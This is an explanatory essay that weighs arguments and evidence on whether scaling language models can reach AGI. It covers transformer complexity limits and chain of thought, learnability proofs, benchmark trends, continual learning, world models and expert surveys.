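Five cups each hide a different coin, and the task is to say where every coin ends up after someone swaps pairs of cups many times. A person follows the swaps one by one. A transformer that has to answer immediately takes in all the swaps together and then runs its layers in order, so the number of layers limits how many steps can each build on the one before. Widening the network lets it do more work in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

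Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe circuits made of simple gates, such as AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. A standard transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the hardest problems of keeping track of a changing situation, including the shell game, lie outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture is true. For any given transformer, some sequence of swaps would then be too long to track, however much the model was trained.

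A network can track a long sequence of swaps by merging neighbouring pairs into single rearrangements, then merging pairs of those, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so a network with dozens of layers might handle any sequence that people care about. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) reports that trained transformers learn methods of this kind. They also avoid tracking by looking back through the text. To locate a character's keys, for example, a model can find the last mention of where someone put them.

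Sometimes a limit has no practical importance at all. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 without relying on any conjecture. It concerns tasks in which a model must apply several functions in turn, each to the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers fails at L such steps if

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

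H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits used to store each number, and n is the length of the input. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536. Even for a network with one layer, the theorem would apply only if n were at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens. For two layers, n would have to be at least about 10¹²³³ tokens.

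Written reasoning removes much of the limit on steps. A model can write down the arrangement of the coins after each swap, so it only ever has to apply one swap to the arrangement it has just written. Every written token goes back in at the first layer. As *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains, T written steps raise the possible number of steps in a row to about T, however few layers the model has. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of writing allow:

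| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Rough number if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | The one-way streets |
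| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The results assume standard conjectures and a slightly idealised transformer.

Experiments on small networks agree with the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained transformers from scratch on problems like the cups. With written steps, they made no errors at any length tested. Erasing the written steps reduced accuracy to chance. Networks that had to answer immediately did worse when the input became too long for their number of layers.

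A critic in 2020 could have correctly said that a model that answered without writing out steps lacked something that a wider network wouldn't supply. Developers then supplied it by letting models write before they answer. But the results about written steps show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. A million written steps may also take more compute than the answer is worth.

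### A claim that learning itself is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five co-authors claimed to prove something much broader, that no method can learn human-like thought from data. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sets out their argument and explains why he thinks it fails in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

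Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a program A, below a certain length, such that

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that suit the situation. The fraction is the score from guessing. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, guessing scores 1%, and the program must beat that by a margin, ε, that doesn't shrink too fast as the situations get larger. This requirement is weak, so a proof that even meeting it is intractable would be remarkable.

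The proof uses a problem that other researchers had already shown to be intractable. The task is to decide, from samples of questions and yes-or-no answers, whether a short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A machine that could learn from any source of data would solve this problem. We could give it the samples, and if it returned a program that beat guessing, we would know that the answers were predictable. Since the problem is intractable, no such machine can work efficiently.

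But this rules out only a machine that can learn from *any* source. Human behaviour is one source, and it is highly structured. For instance, someone predicting people's chess moves can ignore every illegal move. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that nobody can learn to classify photographs, which neural networks do well. It would also apply to telling brighter-than-average images from darker ones. The brightness example is more decisive, because intractability concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and judging brightness stays easy at every size.

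Some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the worst case. For example, people can follow procedures that scramble information, such as ciphers, and nobody could learn to predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such procedures. The learner's task may become much easier if the data include what people write down, and it is artificial if the data leave that out.

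He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like thought is learnable. A proof that it isn't learnable would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for the fact that some network designs suit some kinds of data unusually well. Even a sound proof would give little support to the claim that symbolic mechanisms are needed, because it would apply equally to a hybrid system that had to learn human behaviour from the same data.

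### A flat curve among rising ones

A critic who has no proof can look for an ability that doesn't improve with scale. The evidence would be a series of increasingly large-scale models, made by the same method, whose scores rose on most tests but stayed flat on one.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that each follow a new rule, stayed close to zero from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, while models improved enormously at almost everything else. In mid-2024, this flat trend suggested, probably correctly, that the existing method had a gap. But it didn't show what would fill the gap, or that o3 would score much higher before the end of that year.

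Learning from little experience is now a popular candidate for what language models are missing. A reporter for the publication Transformer passed her driving test after 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's cars have travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. If she averaged 30 miles an hour, she practised for about 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. Waymo's system isn't a language model, however, and the ratio exaggerates the difference. The cars covered many of those miles while carrying passengers, so they didn't need the full total to learn to drive. The reporter had also spent her childhood learning how objects and people move.

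The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Transformer that he doubts people are better at learning in general. He suggests that they may be better at learning what matters in the human world because they have built-in biases, which wouldn't help them predict how a protein folds. If he is right, driving systems might be missing a set of useful assumptions about roads and people, which more data could eventually replace.

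A better test would count the examples that models of different sizes need to learn an unfamiliar task. It would have to use many kinds of task, because a model may have trained on something similar to any one of them. If larger models stopped needing fewer examples while their other scores kept rising, that would be good evidence that a mechanism is missing. Comparing one driver with one fleet can't reveal such a trend because it gives only one data point.

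Reliability over long periods is the other usual candidate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success. If it failed at a steady rate, its horizon would be nearly 4 hours at 80% success, 10 minutes at 99% and a minute at 99.9%. An employer who needs 99% reliability may therefore find the model much less capable than the 12-hour figure suggests. This gap alone doesn't point to a missing mechanism, because halving the failure rate would double all these horizons. It would be worrying if the 99% horizon stayed at 10 minutes while the 50% horizon kept growing.

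Published figures for long tasks are rising, and OpenAI's estimates for its research agents doubled. But those agents still failed more than half the time, so their progress is only weak evidence about the rare failures that matter at 99% success. Rare failures are also hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks in a test are faulty, no model can score above 98%, and a perfectly good system will seem to have reached a limit.

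### Learning that stops when training stops

Some critics base their argument on how language models work rather than on their scores. A model can read notes from last week's job, but its network normally hasn't changed since then, whereas a person's brain keeps changing throughout life.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. He imagines a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds. A transformer is trained to predict each of the program's moves, then its weights are frozen and it plays the game itself. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program did by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.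 A predictor with unlimited computing power could search through all programs until it found the learning program itself, but training a transformer only searches through the things a transformer can do.

He applies the same argument to people. A language model may imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the process that turns the first into the second, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

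Byrnes suggests training a language model on text that excludes linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that depends on it. The model would then be given linear algebra textbooks as input, without any change to its weights. He strongly predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks, because each concept rests on others that the model wasn't trained on, just as understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires knowing what a matrix is.

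One reader commented on Byrnes's post that the model could write notes to itself. For example, it could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suited it, and build on that later. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing helpful notes. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and that for every new token the model must still make sense of the whole text in a single pass, "with fresh eyes".

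A transformer keeps some of the results it computed for earlier tokens, so it doesn't start each new token entirely from scratch. But each layer can use only the results from lower layers, so the number of layers still limits how far one idea can build on another within a pass. The theorems about written reasoning imply that a suitable transformer could carry out any efficient learning procedure one written step at a time. Byrnes accepts this, but says that a model could emulate a computer in this way without understanding what the computer was doing. He and the reader still disagree about what trained models could do with reasonable resources. Running the linear algebra experiment on models of several sizes would help to answer that, but according to Byrnes nobody has done it.

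Another reader thought that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that do eight hours of expert work, since such work includes learning an unfamiliar program. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew. This may well be true, but if every success on a practical task counts as recombination, only a model that builds a new field of knowledge could prove him wrong.

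Developers could also change the weights. This used to work badly in neural networks because learning a new task ruined performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic interference. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the many special methods researchers invented to prevent it, such as protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. They mostly tested these methods on small networks. Larger networks forget much less, particularly after training on a lot of varied data. Scale greatly reduced a problem that had seemed to require a new mechanism, though it didn't eliminate it.

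The same essay argues that getting language models to build on what they already know is a harder, unsolved problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models do this less efficiently, and what they learn from one document doesn't reliably help them with the next. One promising approach is to let a model write notes, then train it to answer without the notes as if it could still see them. The essay leaves open whether such methods will be enough or whether networks need ways of learning that work together across all timescales, as the brain's seem to.

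Byrnes acknowledges that his argument does not apply to retraining of this kind, because the learning would come from the training procedure and not from imitation. Whether such retraining would vindicate him is debatable, since a laboratory that updated its model every night might be using a new mechanism or might just be running the old training procedure more often.

AGI might also not need much of this ability. According to the essay, a mathematician may learn a new area faster than a language model does, but models have apparently still produced new insights in mathematics. The reader who defended note-taking argued similarly that in AI research, models already know most of the relevant concepts and many easy discoveries may remain. Byrnes says that his argument is narrow and shouldn't be taken to mean that language models can't lead to superintelligence.

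### Alternatives that work

Building the missing mechanism and showing what it can do would be more persuasive than any argument about what models lack. Investors have funded several companies to try this. According to Transformer, LeCun's AMI Labs raised over $1 billion for world models, which are systems that predict how actions change a situation. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, also raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people.

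LeCun's and Silver's approaches both have early results. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta built on LeCun's design, moved unfamiliar objects on command. Silver's AlphaZero beat the leading chess program of its time without studying any human games. Because the robot's tasks were short and chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, neither result shows that the method would succeed at open-ended intellectual work.

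It is also unclear whether language models lack a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network's internal activity nevertheless represented the state of the board, and the network used this representation to choose moves. Other researchers trained transformers to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but the map implied by those networks' internal activity contained nonsensical routes. So a language model can learn a world model, but it can also do very well on a test without learning a good one.

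A demonstration can easily mislead. For example, Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with symbolic reasoning, says that an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and that the system proposed a successful design based on a butterfly's wing. A reporter at the publication Transformer and her editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had published work on such structures for decades, so both systems could have drawn on it.

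Convincing evidence for LeCun's approach would require at least a comparison in which a world model and a language model get the same videos, computing power and few hours of practice in an unfamiliar workshop, then plan repairs that neither model's developers had seen in advance. If the world model did much better and larger language models didn't catch up, it would have supplied something they lacked. If adding the world model's method of prediction to a language model then closed the gap, that would show that the method was responsible, rather than some other difference between the systems.

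The alternatives aren't ready for such a test. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares current general-purpose systems to GPT-2. Transformer adds that they will need far more data to improve as much as GPT-3 did. Their current failures are so far weak evidence about what they could become, just as GPT-2's mistakes were weak evidence about what GPT-4 could do. Better handling of physical objects might also be irrelevant to AGI if AGI means the full range of intellectual work. LeCun's supporters would answer that planning a product launch also requires predicting the consequences of actions, but they would have to show that a model trained on the physical world does this better.

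### Ideas that nobody has had

Continual learning, world models and symbols are only the candidates that people have thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have often accepted a theory because it was better than every rival they could imagine, even though there was a better one that no one had thought of. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which parts of the parents' bodies sent out particles that produced similar parts in their children. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

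Reasoning by elimination can fail here because the list of possible missing mechanisms may be incomplete. Showing that language models can learn to process symbols and keep useful notes doesn't establish that a world model is the only remaining candidate. The same problem weakens the common reply that critics should name the missing mechanism or admit that there isn't one, because a mechanism can be missing before anyone is able to name it, as the transformer was in 2010.

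Critics can make the same mistake by assuming that a task needs a certain mechanism because they can't think of another way to do it. Hofstadter was wrong for this reason when he held that a machine would need something like a full human mind to play grandmaster chess. The possibility of unknown ideas should therefore make both sides less confident, without favouring either. It was just as real before language models succeeded at anything, so it can't help us interpret their successes or failures.

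### What experts believe

When the evidence is inconclusive, one option is to ask experts. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. The survey's most cited result, which The Decoder covered in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

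The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

The question about scaling is closest to the scale-alone claim, but "current AI approaches" could mean several things. AAAI carried out the whole study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were appearing, so a respondent might have counted long reasoning as a current approach or as an advance that was still needed. The answers also don't show what respondents thought was missing.

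A question about reasoning came closer to that. Of those who answered, 61.8% said a system would need at least 50% symbolic techniques to reason at a human level. This is weaker support for the symbolic-need claim than it sounds, because nobody has defined what it means for a system to be 50% symbolic, and a language model that calls a program interpreter could count as almost any percentage. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. These researchers may know more about what reasoning requires, but they may also overrate their own methods.

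Other surveys show how much answers depend on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey one year before.

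Expertise improves forecasts most when forecasters find out quickly and often whether they were right, as they do with the weather. Sarma and colleagues note that hardly any forecasts about AGI have come due, so nobody has a record of being right about it. They also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so knowing more about neural networks evidently doesn't settle the question.

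Financial interests don't settle the question either, since companies that sell language models have a reason to say scaling will work and the founders of AMI Labs and Ineffable have a reason to say it won't. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has less to gain from playing down scaling than those founders do, but in a 2026 interview he gave about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.
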